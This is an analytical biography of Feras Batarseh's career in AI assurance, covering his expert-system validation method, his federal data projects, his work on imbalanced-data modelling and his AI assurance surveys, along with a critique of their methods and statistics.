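# Feras A. Batarseh: career and work on validating and assuring AI systems

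## Career, federal work and the terms of the field

Feras A. Batarseh is a computer engineer at Virginia Tech who studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and justify trust in them. He and his colleague Laura Freeman call this subject AI assurance. His 2011 doctorate was on testing programs that reason from an expert's rules. He then built data systems for US federal agencies and taught at several universities around Washington. He now directs a laboratory that makes machine-learning models for agriculture and water supply.

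The systems he tests have changed a good deal over those years. In an older rule-based system, an engineer can read a rule that a banker dictated and ask the banker whether it is right. A machine-learning model's parameters are fitted to data, so an engineer mostly has to judge them by their results. Batarseh treats testing both kinds of system as one line of work. In an essay for LSE Business Review, written while he was at George Mason University in Virginia, he argued that data science had given "a new face" to the older rule-based systems. He also warned that premature claims of success could make AI fail again, as they had in the 1980s.

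### The terms

A knowledge-based system is a program that reasons from rules and facts. Its knowledge base holds the rules, and its inference engine applies them to each case. Expert systems are the subset whose knowledge comes from human experts rather than other sources, as Batarseh (2011) points out in *Incremental Lifecycle Validation Of Knowledge-based Systems Through Commonkads*. His dissertation uses the example of a bank that requires a first deposit of at least $200. The rule might be to refuse to open an account if the customer is new and the deposit is below $200. When a new customer arrives with $100, the inference engine matches those facts to the rule, and the system rejects the application.

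Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification and is internally consistent and complete. As Batarseh uses the term, an engineer does this without running the program. For example, if a second rule opened an account for anyone depositing more than $150, a customer with $175 would get two opposite answers. Someone reading the rules carefully would find the contradiction before it affected a customer.

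Validation means checking that the system does what its experts and users need in the real world, which requires running it. Batarseh gives the bank three test cases: a deposit below $200, one of exactly $200 and one above. The exact case can catch a programmer's mistake of writing "at or below" instead of "below". In the case he writes out in full, the tester opens a new account, fills in the personal details and deposits $100, expecting a refusal. The system accepts the money, so the test fails, and someone must correct the system and run the case again.

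If a typist had put $20 into the specification and the programmer had followed it, the program would pass verification, and only a comparison with what the bank's staff would do could expose the error. That comparison depends heavily on the staff's judgment. Batarseh adopted a definition from his doctoral adviser, Avelino Gonzalez, and colleagues, under which a valid system gives output equivalent to a human expert's on the same input. He concedes that experts can disagree in good faith. Physicians disagreed when they evaluated MYCIN, an early medical expert system.

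A lifecycle is the sequence of stages in which a team analyses, designs, builds, tests and maintains a system. In a traditional lifecycle the team goes through the stages once, and in a spiral lifecycle it goes through them several times, testing each time. Errors are easier to fix when they are found early. Changing $20 to $200 in a requirements document takes a moment, but making the same correction after release means tracking down accounts that the bank should never have opened. Batarseh's dissertation proposed a way to build validation into the whole lifecycle.

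### Degrees and posts

Batarseh earned a bachelor's degree from Princess Sumaya University for Technology in Jordan in 2006. He then moved to the University of Central Florida in Orlando, where he earned a master's degree in computer engineering in 2007 and a doctorate in spring 2011.

His first known job after that was as a program manager on the Data Mining and Advanced Analytics team at MicroStrategy, a business-intelligence software company in Tysons Corner, Virginia. According to his speaker biography on Underline, he helped federal agencies and other institutions develop data infrastructure and data-mining applications. His biographies give no dates for the job but place it before George Mason, where the first course on his teaching list ran in spring 2016, so he most likely held it sometime between 2011 and early 2016.

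At George Mason University he was a research assistant professor in the College of Science and director of Turing Research, an applied AI group. The best available guide to when he held the post is his list of courses there, which runs from spring 2016 to autumn 2020. Around 2019 the university's *Applied Artificial Intelligence (AAI) Research Group* page listed two faculty members, Batarseh and the data scientist Ruixin Yang. This may be Turing Research under another name, but no public source confirms it. The AAI group wanted to apply machine learning to public policy, and named hidden bias, incomplete datasets and blind spots in data collection among the remaining obstacles.

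According to Virginia Tech's *Feras Batarseh* page, besides teaching at George Mason during these years, he taught computer architecture at George Washington University (2017), introductory data science at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (2018–19), and analytics and visualization at Georgetown University (autumn 2019). He also studied outside engineering, earning a graduate certificate in project leadership from Cornell (2016), another in public policy economics from Oxford (2020), and a Juris Master, a law degree for people who do not intend to practise, from George Mason (2022).

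Batarseh moved to Virginia Tech around the turn of 2021. He still had a course at George Mason in autumn 2020, and the survey of AI assurance that he and his co-authors published in April 2021 lists him in electrical and computer engineering at Virginia Tech. He was a research associate professor there and a fellow of the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a Virginia network of universities for cybersecurity research. He taught graduate research courses in electrical and computer engineering until spring 2022.

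He then moved, probably in the same year, to Biological Systems Engineering, the department that covers farms, food and water. His page there still lists a book due in October 2022 as "upcoming", so the page was presumably written before that month. By the time of its 2024 symposium, the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative listed him on its *Feras Batarseh* page as an associate professor with both the Initiative and the department.

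Associate professor is the better-supported answer for Batarseh's present rank, but a recent promotion is possible. He used that title on his personal page in May 2026, and Virginia Tech used it on his departmental page in June and on its *Faculty* list in late July. Riga Stradins University (RSU), in Latvia, described him as a professor in March, though it may have used the word loosely. Virginia Tech's pages could also be out of date, given the book that has been listed as upcoming since 2022.

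### Federal work and *Federal Data Science*

Feras Batarseh's Commonwealth Cyber Initiative biography lists him as a data engineering consultant for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the US Department of Agriculture. The public record contains only his job title for the USAID work. More is known about his work for the Department of Agriculture, which was at its Economic Research Service.

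The department funded, and George Mason managed, a project to bring data from many outside sources into one system. By January 2017 Batarseh, Yang and Lin Deng had a version in use. Much of the difficulty came from inconsistent formats. One source might record a $70 trade in German tyres as a line of abbreviations, another in something close to English, and a third as a single run of letters and digits. The team built lookup tables that turn "GER", "GR" and "Germany" into one standard entry, and did the same for dates and products. Such tables standardize spelling more easily than they resolve ambiguity. If a line contains Germany, the US and the word "exports" in no fixed order, somebody who knows the source still has to decide which country was the exporter.

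The team put development time at 45 months, compared with 81 months for a traditionally built system of similar size. This is weak evidence about the method because it compares only two projects.

Batarseh and Yang's *Federal Data Science*, from the same period, went on sale as an e-book in September 2017, though library records date it 2018. The publisher's description, on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, begins with the open-government initiative of 2009 and the big-data initiative of 2012, which left agencies needing to share their data and use it to plan ahead as well as react to events. Other people wrote most of the thirteen chapters, including accounts of government data work in Canada, France, China and Spain. Batarseh alone wrote the opening chapter, about a day in the life of a federal analyst and a federal contractor. He and Yang wrote a chapter making the case for AI in government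 and another on a lifecycle for agricultural data systems. He also wrote a chapter with three others on automation tools for federal agricultural data.

The lifecycle chapter uses association rules, a technique that shops use to find out which goods customers buy together. Batarseh and Yang had already used it for testing in the agriculture project, to find errors that occur together. A rule has the form "when part A fails, part B fails too". Its support is the share of all records in which both parts fail, and its confidence is the share of A's failures in which B also fails. If A fails in 20 of 100 test rounds, and B also fails in 16 of those 20, the support is 16% and the confidence is 80%. An engineer who has just found an error in A would test B next.

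The team assembled 633 rows of data on a system of 11 modules. One rule linked an error in the second function of module 1 to an error in the first function of module 6, with a confidence of 0.805. The team counted a confidence of 0.75 or higher as very high and sent its testers to that function.

Confidence can be misleading. If B fails in 80 of 100 rounds whatever happens to A, the rule still has 80% confidence, even though A's failure doesn't help predict B's. The usual correction is lift, the confidence divided by B's overall failure rate, which is 1 in this case. This problem could apply to the function flagged in module 6. The rules predicted it more often than any other function across all rounds, more than 150 times, so it may simply have been prone to failure. The team calculated lift but ranked its predictions by confidence, and it did not report whether testers who followed the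 rules found more errors than testers who did not.

### *Data Democracy*

Batarseh and Yang's *Data Democracy* (2020) covers the wider question of who owns data and who gets to use it. According to the publisher's summary, everything a person clicks, buys or drives becomes a data point, yet that person neither owns the data nor can see most of it. The book also covers misleading data, which one of Batarseh's chapters addresses.

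Another chapter, *The application of artificial intelligence in software engineering*, by Batarseh, Mohod and colleagues, reviews uses of AI in five phases of the software lifecycle: requirements, design, development, testing, and release and maintenance. Most of the applications reviewed were small or theoretical, and none dealt with the human side, such as communication between teams.

*Foundations of Data Imbalance and Solutions for a Data Democracy* (Kulkarni, Batarseh and Chong, 2021) is the text of the book's fifth chapter, on the false pictures that imbalanced data can give. Kulkarni, Batarseh and Chong used records of about 595,000 drivers from the insurer Porto Seguro to predict who would file a claim in the following year. Of these drivers, 21,694 had filed one, or about one for every 26 who had not. A logistic regression, a standard model that gives each driver a probability of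 claiming, reached 96% accuracy by predicting that nobody would claim. In the test data, it was right about the 172,085 drivers without a claim but missed all 6,479 who had one.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because it combines results for the two groups. Recall, the share of actual claims the model identifies, was zero. Precision, the share of flagged drivers who claim, could not be calculated because the model flagged no drivers.

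The authors then changed the mix of the training data in six ways. Three methods remove drivers who did not claim. Random undersampling drops them until the groups are equal in size, while Tomek links and edited nearest neighbours drop only those who closely resemble claimants. The other three add claimants. Random oversampling duplicates existing ones, and SMOTE and ADASYN create artificial ones with values between those of real ones.

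| Method | Drivers without / with a claim after resampling | Accuracy | Claims caught in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573,518 / 21,694 | 96% | 0 of 6,479 |
| Tomek links | 563,777 / 21,694 | 96% | 0 of 6,427 |
| Edited nearest neighbours | 516,426 / 21,694 | 96% | 0 of 6,433 |
| Random undersampling | 21,694 / 21,694 | 59% | 3,622 of 6,500 |
| Random oversampling | 573,518 / 573,518 | 59% | 94,386 of 172,228 |
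| SMOTE | 573,518 / 573,518 | 58% | 97,340 of 171,855 |
| ADASYN | 573,518 / 578,497 | 58% | 100,007 of 173,541 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that oversampling worked better than undersampling on this problem. Judging by the counts, though, all the methods that made the groups roughly equal seem to have worked about equally well, and the two that left them unequal seem to have had no effect. The researchers warn that undersampling discards records that may matter and that oversampling can make a model overfit the copied records, and they advise trying several methods.

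The chapter also swaps recall and precision. It reports a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.56 after random undersampling, but its own counts give a recall of 0.56 (3,622 claims out of 6,500) and a precision of 0.60. The swap happens because the printed code passes the predictions and the true answers to the scoring functions in the wrong order.

A more serious problem is that the authors balanced the data before setting aside the test portion, so half the drivers in the test had filed claims, compared with about 36 in 1,000 in reality. At the real rate, the undersampled model would flag about 375 of every 1,000 drivers, and only about 20 of those would file claims. The claim rate would be 5.4% among flagged drivers against 3.6% among all drivers, a much weaker result than 59% accuracy suggests.

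The data may not have needed rebalancing. The original model flagged only drivers whose predicted probability of a claim was above one half, and because there were so few claims, no driver in the test reached that level. Lowering the cut-off to around 4% would have made the model flag some drivers without any change to the data.

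## The doctorate: testing an expert system while it is built

Batarseh's adviser, Avelino Gonzalez, had already spent years studying how to test expert systems. In *Validation and verification of intelligent systems*, Gonzalez and Barr (2000) tried to define both terms because they saw "great confusion" about them among researchers. Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, so in 1996 Gonzalez, Abel and Knauf proposed a smaller set of tests meant to be as good as the full one. A year later, Gonzalez and Abel judged that set still too large and reduced it again.

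Engineers using these methods pick their tests once, before testing starts. Batarseh wanted the results of each round of tests to guide the choice of the next, and he wanted testing to run through the whole lifecycle. He added testing to CommonKADS, an existing lifecycle that he considered the most widely used for knowledge-based systems. CommonKADS grew out of work at the University of Amsterdam and a European research programme that ran from 1983 to 1998.

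An engineer using CommonKADS fills in six "models" and then turns them into a program. The models are sets of worksheets and diagrams about the organization, its tasks and its experts' knowledge. None of them includes a validation procedure. One worksheet has a space for validation results, but the engineer has to work out how to get them.

### From models to tests

Batarseh called his method MAVERICK, for "Method for Automated Validation Embedded into the Reusable and Incremental CommonKADS". He tried it on a program that assigns rented homes to applicants in the Netherlands, a case study from the CommonKADS textbook. The program has 40 rules, including one that gives somebody living alone a home in the smallest size class and others that base the rent class on the applicant's income and age. A data typist enters the applications, an assigner matches applicants to homes, and a magazine editor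 publishes the results.

The engineer writes the tests after finishing each group of models, while the details are still fresh. Each test lists the inputs, the steps and the result the expert expects.

| Model | What it records | Example of a test in the housing system |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Who does which task, and with what knowledge | The assigner cannot open the magazine editor's screen |
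| Task | The inputs, outputs and order of each task | An assignment uses the right application and the right home |
| Agent | What each user does and needs | The assigner can reach the applicant database |
| Knowledge | The expert's rules | An 18-year-old living alone on €1,000 a year gets a suitable home |
| Communication | Messages between users and the system | An order for an assessment appears on the assigner's screen |
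| Design | The program's parts and how they connect | None listed |

This produced 188 tests. Of these, 150 are combinations of family size, age and income that all check how the system assigns a home.

Batarseh argued that tests drawn from the models cover the whole system, since everything in the system comes from the models. But a mistake in a model can end up in both the program and its test. If the engineer misheard the expert and wrote down the wrong rent class, the program could give the wrong answer and still pass. In MAVERICK, the expert and engineer therefore inspect the worksheets and diagrams together, once after the first five models and again after the design model, before anyone writes the program.

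### Choosing the tests for each round

After the inspections, the engineer builds the system in rounds, each time adding to the program, running some of the tests and fixing the errors they expose. A software tool that Batarseh wrote ranks the tests and selects the highest-ranked ones.

The ranking starts with a score for each test, which the engineer and the expert set together:

local importance = (dependency + domain importance + criticality + occurrence) / 4

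Each of the four ratings runs from 1 to 5. Dependency measures how far the test relies on earlier models, domain importance how central the function is to the subject, criticality how much the task matters to the organization, and occurrence how often the task comes up. The test with the 18-year-old gets ratings of 4, 5, 5 and 5, for a local importance of 4.75. The test of the assigner's access to the magazine screen gets 1, 0, 5 and 5, for 2.75, although 0 is not on Batarseh's scale.

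The tool then takes into account how the test's model is doing:

global importance = local importance × model weight

All six weights start at 5 out of 10 and change after every round. Suppose one test has a local importance of 5 and comes from a task model with a weight of 3, while another has a local importance of 2 and comes from a design model with a weight of 8. Their scores are 15 and 16, so the test with the lower local importance runs first.

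A third formula suggests how many tests to run:

tests per round = (number of test cases − number of rules) / project size

Project size is the number of modules in the design. The housing system has six, so the result is (188 − 40) / 6, or about 25 tests per round. Batarseh expected the formula to give more tests than there are rules, but 25 is fewer than the system's 40 rules. If an engineer divided the same program into twelve modules, the formula would give about 12 tests per round, even though the program would be no safer. Batarseh lets the engineer choose a different number.

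The rule for changing the weights is harder to pin down. Batarseh writes that testing should intensify for the model that failed the most in the previous round, but his formula and his example of it point in opposite directions. With the brackets that it seems to need, the formula is:

model weight = (100 − percentage of tests passed) / 10

If 30% of a model's tests fail, the formula gives a weight of 3, but Batarseh's example gives 7. Using the example's method, a test with a local importance of 4 would score 28 in the failing model and 40 in a model that had passed everything, so the failing model would get fewer tests. Using the formula, the scores would be 12 and 0, and the failing model would come first, as he intended. However, he also tells the engineer to stop when every weight reaches 10, which makes sense only if weights are calculated as in the example. He seems to have used one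 number for both how much the engineer can trust a model and how urgently it needs testing.

### The author's 20 errors

To evaluate MAVERICK, Batarseh put errors into the housing system himself and checked whether the tests exposed them. He first ran all 188 tests on the original system and found nothing wrong. He then added 20 errors: three in the worksheets, three in the diagrams, one in the design and 13 in the program and its rules. In one worksheet, for example, he gave the assigner's job to the data typist. He left out the expert's inspection to measure the tests alone.

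Over five rounds of 25 tests, he found 18 of the 20 errors. One of the two he missed was the only error in the design, which is unsurprising because his list has no tests from the design model. The other was a wrong step in a diagram of the system's reasoning. He thought the inspection might have caught both.

Thirteen of the 18 turned up in the first round, when every model had the same weight, so the method's main novelty, feedback from earlier results, had not yet had any effect. Batarseh also didn't compare the results with those of 25 randomly chosen tests, so there is no way to tell whether ranking the tests helped.

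His log of the five rounds, printed in an appendix, shows that the tool set weights by the formula, not as in the example. The log gives weights out of 100 instead of 10. After the first round, 21 of the knowledge model's 156 tests (13%) had passed, and its new weight was 87. The communication model's weight fell to 0 once all six of its tests had passed. Both weights fit the formula and contradict the example. In the abstract of the 2013 journal version, Batarseh and Gonzalez write only that earlier results guide the use of later tests, which gives no reason to prefer the example.

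Even so, failed tests did not guide the testing recorded in this log. The tool calculates the pass rate over all of a model's tests, including those not yet run, so an untested model gets the same top weight as one that has failed every test. The log also contains no failed tests, despite the 13 errors in the first round, so its weights measure only how much of each model remained to be tested. Perhaps Batarseh corrected the errors and marked the tests as passed before the tool recalculated the weights.

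In his results chapter, Batarseh reports that the fifth round included test 187 but not test 121. Both tests belong to the knowledge model and so have the same weight, but test 121 has the higher local importance (4.75 against 3.5) and should have come first. The log also conflicts with his account, since it shows that the tool picked tests 112 to 136 for that round. Batarseh may have chosen some tests by hand, since he advises engineers to skip tests that are very similar to each other. Two of his 18 finds came from tests 1 and 187, which are not in the logged selection.

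### The students' 80 errors

In the second experiment, seven students at the university, four of them doctoral students, each put errors into a copy of the housing system. They sent lists of the errors to a third party, and Batarseh ran his tests without seeing the lists. This was a much better check than finding errors he had planted himself. He found 60 of the students' 80 errors, which brought his total to 78 out of 100.

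He then ruled that 17 of the 22 misses were not fair tests of the method. He classed seven as verification errors, which concern internal consistency or completeness, and ten as syntax errors, a label he applied both to edits that crash the program and to some that he thought made no difference. Without these 17, he had found 78 of 83 errors, or 94%, and he made this his official result. He argued that MAVERICK is strictly a validation method and that judging it on other kinds of error would be unfair, though he accepted that all of them cause trouble in real software.

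| Who seeded the errors | Seeded | Found | Misses excluded | Rate before exclusions | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batarseh | 20 | 18 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Student "Red" | 9 | 4 | 4 | 44% | 80% |
| Student "Blue" | 6 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Student "Yellow" | 8 | 3 | 4 | 38% | 75% |
| Student "White" | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 100% |
| Student "Orange" | 15 | 14 | 1 | 93% | 100% |
| Student "Brown" | 12 | 11 | 1 | 92% | 100% |
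| Student "Grey" | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| All | 100 | 78 | 17 | 78% | 94% |

It is reasonable to judge a validation method on validation errors, but to do so fairly, someone would have had to sort all 100 errors before the testing, without knowing which ones the tests would catch. Batarseh sorted them after he knew, and he excluded only errors that had been missed. He kept all 78 that had been found, including four that he credits to compiling or running the program without a test case.

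He also treated similar errors differently depending on whether he had found them. When Brown deleted a rule, Batarseh missed the error and excluded it on the grounds that deleting a rule is a verification error. Grey also deleted a rule, but a test exposed it, and Batarseh counted it as a success. Yellow twice changed the number 50, which the program uses as a marker in its list of homes. Batarseh missed both changes and decided that they were not real errors. When Orange changed the same marker, the tests revealed that one home was going to several applicants, and Batarseh counted two successes. If he had included only these three misses, the rate would have been 78 of 86, or 91%.

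Another reason to count the missed errors is that Batarseh had told the students they could insert redundant rules and inconsistent logic, which are verification errors by his own definition. 78% is the better estimate of the share of a system's errors that MAVERICK would find.

Batarseh calculated 95% confidence intervals of 89% to 99% for his 94% result and 70% to 86% for the 78% result. He expected results in these ranges on any similar system. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent trials, but many were not. Orange made the same change in four neighbouring rules and a different change in four more. One test exposed all the errors in each group, so eight of the counted successes came from only two kinds of change.

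The detection rate also varied widely from person to person, between 38% and 93% before the exclusions. Counting each of the eight people as one observation gives an average rate of 71%, with an interval of roughly 52% to 91%. Even this interval accounts only for differences between people's errors in one small program, so it is of little use in predicting how the method would do on another system.

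### The time comparison

Batarseh also compared MAVERICK with two older validation methods. With EMBODY, the engineer charts the expert's reasoning while collecting it and checks the chart for gaps and contradictions. With VIVA, the engineer links the knowledge, the design and the program, and checks that the links are complete and correct. Batarseh applied each method to the housing system and recorded how many hours he spent on each.

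| Method | Validation work | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| MAVERICK | 38 hours | 93 hours |
| EMBODY | 47 hours | 97 hours |
| VIVA | 49 hours | 106 hours |

These figures come from one person, who had invented one of the three methods and already knew the system. He assumed that the programming would take 32 hours whichever method he used. MAVERICK's lead over EMBODY shrinks from nine hours to four when the whole project is counted, mainly because filling in the CommonKADS models took longer than EMBODY's way of collecting knowledge.

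The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy. Batarseh seeded no errors for it because, he said, many of the errors he had seeded earlier were in CommonKADS models, which the other methods don't use. It is therefore unclear whether EMBODY and VIVA took longer because they were more thorough or were less accurate as well as slower.

It is also unclear whether choosing tests was worth the time on a system of this size. Batarseh spent four hours rating the tests and 11 entering them into the tool, but only eight running them. His five rounds left out a third of the 188 tests, which would save about four hours at most. Choosing tests could be more worthwhile on a large system where engineers run the same tests many times, and Batarseh expected the tool to work better with more tests. But someone would still have to rate and enter every one. He listed trials on larger systems, preferably in industry,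 as future work.

### Two papers with Gonzalez

In 2013 Batarseh and Gonzalez published the method in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*, with a more modest claim than Batarseh had made in his dissertation. In the dissertation's abstract, he had promised a "minimal" set of tests with "complete and effective" coverage of the system. In the article, they called the set "efficient" and the coverage "effective". The more modest wording fits the evidence better, because Batarseh never showed that a smaller set would have failed, and his tests had missed some errors.

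In their next paper, *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Batarseh and Gonzalez (2015) reviewed the main validation methods from the years when the field was prominent and reassessed them in light of later advances. They found that the field's importance had declined over the previous decade and that research had fallen drastically. They considered the problem unsolved because companies building knowledge-based systems still lacked rigorous ways to validate them.

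## Defining and grading AI assurance with Laura Freeman

In December 2019, about a year before Batarseh moved to Virginia Tech, the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (CCI) held a workshop on trustworthy AI in Arlington, Virginia. Laura Freeman, a Virginia Tech statistician, was among the two dozen or so experts there. She wanted to understand "how the algorithms work and when they break" before anyone used them where they could endanger people. Engineers can check ordinary software line by line, but they have no master copy to check a trained model against, according to Virginia Tech's *Assurance in artificial intelligence becomes focus of Commonwealth Cyber Initiative workshop*.

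Freeman and Batarseh later worked on this problem together at the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (CCI), which set up a testbed for checking datasets for bias and other faults. In the initiative's *CCI Researchers Building Trust in AI*, Freeman describes how the team sets a goal, decides what to measure, collects data, evaluates it and repeats the process. To find bias, the team might compare results by race or gender, or look for a simple imbalance in the data like the one in Batarseh's insurance records.

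### The definition

*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines AI assurance and reviews the research on it. Batarseh designed the study and led the writing. Chih-Hao Huang of George Mason University found and organized the papers, and Freeman reviewed the manuscript and advised.

They define AI assurance as a process, applied at every stage of the lifecycle, that ensures an intelligent system's outcomes have eight properties. They don't define most of these properties, so the readings below are only plausible interpretations, using the example of a model that decides who gets a bank loan.

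| Property | Possible meaning for a loan model |
|---|---|
| Valid | Its decisions meet the bank's real needs |
| Verified | It matches its written specification |
| Data-driven | Its decisions rest on evidence from past loans |
| Trustworthy | The bank and its customers have good reason to rely on it |
| Explainable to a layman | A customer who is refused can understand why |
| Ethical in the context of its deployment | Using a model for this decision is acceptable in this setting |
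| Unbiased in its learning | Its training did not skew it against some customers |
| Fair to its users | It treats different customers justly |

The idea of testing at every stage comes from Batarseh's doctorate. He and his colleagues add that engineers should judge outcomes at the level of the whole system, where someone makes the decision. A loan model could predict defaults well and still lead to bad lending if the bank's staff misread its scores.

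The authors meant the list of properties to cover every kind of AI, but "data-driven" seems to exclude expert systems like the housing program, whose rules came from people. They also adopt a definition of validation as checking that a system "satisfies specified requirements". By that definition, the bank program with $20 mistyped into its specification would be valid, although validation was supposed to catch this kind of error. Five months later, *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* (Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021) returned to the older distinction between validation and verification.

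Fairness is harder still, because different measures of it can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for loans, and 50 from the first town and 30 from the second would repay. A model that predicted perfectly would approve exactly those 80, so the second town would get fewer loans. If the bank wanted to approve 40 from each town, it would have to refuse ten people in the first who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not. Either policy could be called fair, and an engineer can't test for fairness until somebody chooses one.

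Batarseh and colleagues also write, wrongly, that people have rarely used the word "assurance" for conventional software. Virginia Tech's article on the 2019 workshop traces AI assurance back to software assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, begin with the classical principles for assuring high-risk computer systems and then apply them to AI.

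The website of Batarseh's A3 Lab now gives a longer definition, adding that outcomes should be "resilient against adversaries" and "robust within its domain". The site credits this wording to the 2021 survey, but the survey's definition contains neither phrase. The additions suit a lab that studies attacks on water systems and farms. No standards body appears to have adopted either version, and nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of them.

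### Grading the research

Batarseh and colleagues found the literature on assurance tangled and contradictory, and thought practitioners had trouble finding a method to suit their systems. They searched for work published between 1985 and 2021 on nine kinds of AI, from expert systems to deep learning, and graded more than 200 papers. They gave each paper one point or none on each of ten metrics, then added up the points to get its score.

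Four of the graded papers are Batarseh's own. The 2013 paper presents the expert-system method from his doctorate, the 2015 paper reviews the validation field, and the 2019 paper is about removing bias from data. The fourth, listed under Kulkarni's name, appears to be the *Data Democracy* chapter on insurance claims.

| A paper gets a point if | 2013 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It deals specifically with AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
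| It describes a formal method | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its authors declare successful results | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It comes with a big dataset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its method could work on big real-world systems | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its authors declare that they achieved an assured system | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its method has no obvious limitations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its method extends to many AI systems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
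| It includes a real-world application | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It compares its method with others | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **8** | **9** |

Only two papers in the survey scored higher than the 2020 chapter, even though it swaps recall and precision and tests its models on artificially balanced data. These errors did not lower its score because none of the ten metrics measures whether a paper's results are correct.

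The 2013 paper's score also looks generous. It is one of only two expert-system papers that received a point for system size, although Batarseh tried the method on the small housing program. The survey does not explain how its authors handled the conflict of interest in grading their own papers, or whether more than one person graded each paper.

The 2015 review scores low mainly because a review has no method, dataset or success of its own to report. Gonzalez and Barr's 2000 paper, the source of the survey's definitions of verification and validation, gets 1 out of 10. A 2006 theology dissertation on consciousness in AI gets 7, including points for its dataset and the size of its system.

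Two of the ten points are given for declaring success, so a careful paper that reports a failure can score no more than 8. It may also lose the point for limitations. The survey calls that metric "mentioned limitations" but gives the point to methods without obvious limitations, which could penalize authors who disclose them.

Because every point counts the same, very different papers can get the same total. For example, one team might try a formal method for AI on a large hospital system, publish a big dataset, compare the method with its rivals and report that it failed. Another might try a formal method for AI on a toy program, declare success twice, show no obvious limitations and offer a method that would extend to other systems. Both papers would score 6, but the hospital paper would be far more useful to someone choosing a method for a hospital.

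Batarseh and colleagues' grades give little support to their conclusion that the most successful methods were specific to one kind of AI and one goal. Of the 16 papers that scored 9 or 10, nine earned the point for extending to many AI systems, and they classed one of the two papers with a perfect score as "generic".

Batarseh and Freeman considered counting citations but decided not to. Publishers index papers inconsistently, so counts were often missing, and some counts include self-citations while others do not. Batarseh and Freeman thought citations would raise more questions than their own expert judgments would. This is a reasonable argument against citations, but it doesn't show that their judgments are reliable.

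The authors said they wanted to help readers sort through a large literature, and the individual metrics can do that. Someone who needs a method with a dataset and a comparison can look for papers that earned both points. The total score is much less useful, and even a perfect one would not show that any particular AI system was safe.

The survey also forecasts growth in assurance research from trend lines for 11 categories of AI. A p-value is the probability of getting a trend at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real trend, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The trend lines' p-values range from 0.15 for reinforcement learning to 0.97 for expert systems, so none of them is good evidence of growth. The field may still have been growing, since the survey lists far more papers from 2018 to 2020 than from any earlier three-year period.

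### Scoring models instead of papers

A year later, Batarseh helped to develop two procedures for scoring AI models themselves. *Model-Agnostic Scoring Methods for Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Sikder, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022) describes them as "model-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on the kind of model or the field where people use it. The first author, Md Nazmul Kabir Sikder, was then a graduate student at Virginia Tech and is now a research assistant professor at Old Dominion University.

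The Adversarial Logging Scoring Pipeline mainly addresses security. It improves a model using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do. It also records and scores the model's actions to detect inputs an attacker designed to mislead it, and checks the training data. These steps run in parallel.

The Requirements Feedback Scoring Pipeline relies on users and runs its steps in sequence. It uses a Bayesian approach to search for the best hyper-parameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Such an approach typically uses the results of settings already tried to choose the next ones. The pipeline also combines users' input with statistical measures to score subjective goals such as ethical behaviour.

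Sikder and colleagues tested the pipelines on several cases, including a water distribution network and a telecommunications network. In the abstract, they say they will illustrate the pipelines' benefits, but they give no figures there. The important evidence would be whether high-scoring models later fail less often than low-scoring ones.

A score based on users' opinions also depends on which users are asked. Suppose a water company's engineers rate a model's fairness at 9 out of 10 and its customers rate it at 3. With eight engineers and two customers on the panel, the average is 7.8. With two engineers and eight customers, the same model averages 4.2.

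A single total can also hide a serious weakness. If a system that controls a water supply scored 9 for accuracy, 9 for explainability and 1 for security, its average would be a respectable 6.3, but the security score would be the more useful warning. The US standards agency NIST is developing CoRIx, a measure of how well an AI system keeps working in different real-world settings. CoRIx produces a tree of results rather than a single number, according to NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out that few existing resources evaluate both how people design, develop and deploy an AI system and the outcomes it produces. They designed a framework for outside assessors that covers both.

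### The consensus article and the book

In *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (2022), Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues also tried to get other researchers to agree on what assurance involves. They argue that people will not widely adopt an algorithm until engineers can give assurances that it will perform as intended. They propose measuring an algorithm's capabilities and risks in six areas: data quality, algorithm performance, statistical considerations, trustworthiness, security and explainability. Their proposal is closer to a testing plan than the 2021 definition, partly because it does not list ethics or fairness, although "trustworthiness" could cover both.

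Batarseh and Freeman edited *AI Assurance* (2022), which has 16 chapters in three parts. The first part covers foundations such as ethics, bias and explainable AI. The second presents methods, including ways to detect outliers and separate cause from correlation. The third applies assurance to economics, healthcare, engineering, farming and public policy.

In the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI researchers write book on trusting artificial intelligence* (2023), Batarseh says the book offers literature reviews and new methods for researchers, best practices and studies of the choices engineers make when they deploy AI for practitioners, and ways to evaluate algorithms used in government for policymakers. He advises readers without a technical background to begin with chapters 1, 2, 5 and 6.

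Other people from universities, industry and government wrote many of the chapters. The editors wrote an opening note, and Batarseh co-wrote at least two chapters, one on assurance in precision farming and one on using neglected "dark data" in policymaking.

George Mason University's *Call for Book Chapters* gave the book's subtitle as "Towards Valid, Explainable, Fair, and Ethical AI", but the published subtitle replaces "Valid" with "Trustworthy" and "Fair" with "Safe". None of the 16 chapter titles mentions safety.

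### Views on trustworthy and safe AI

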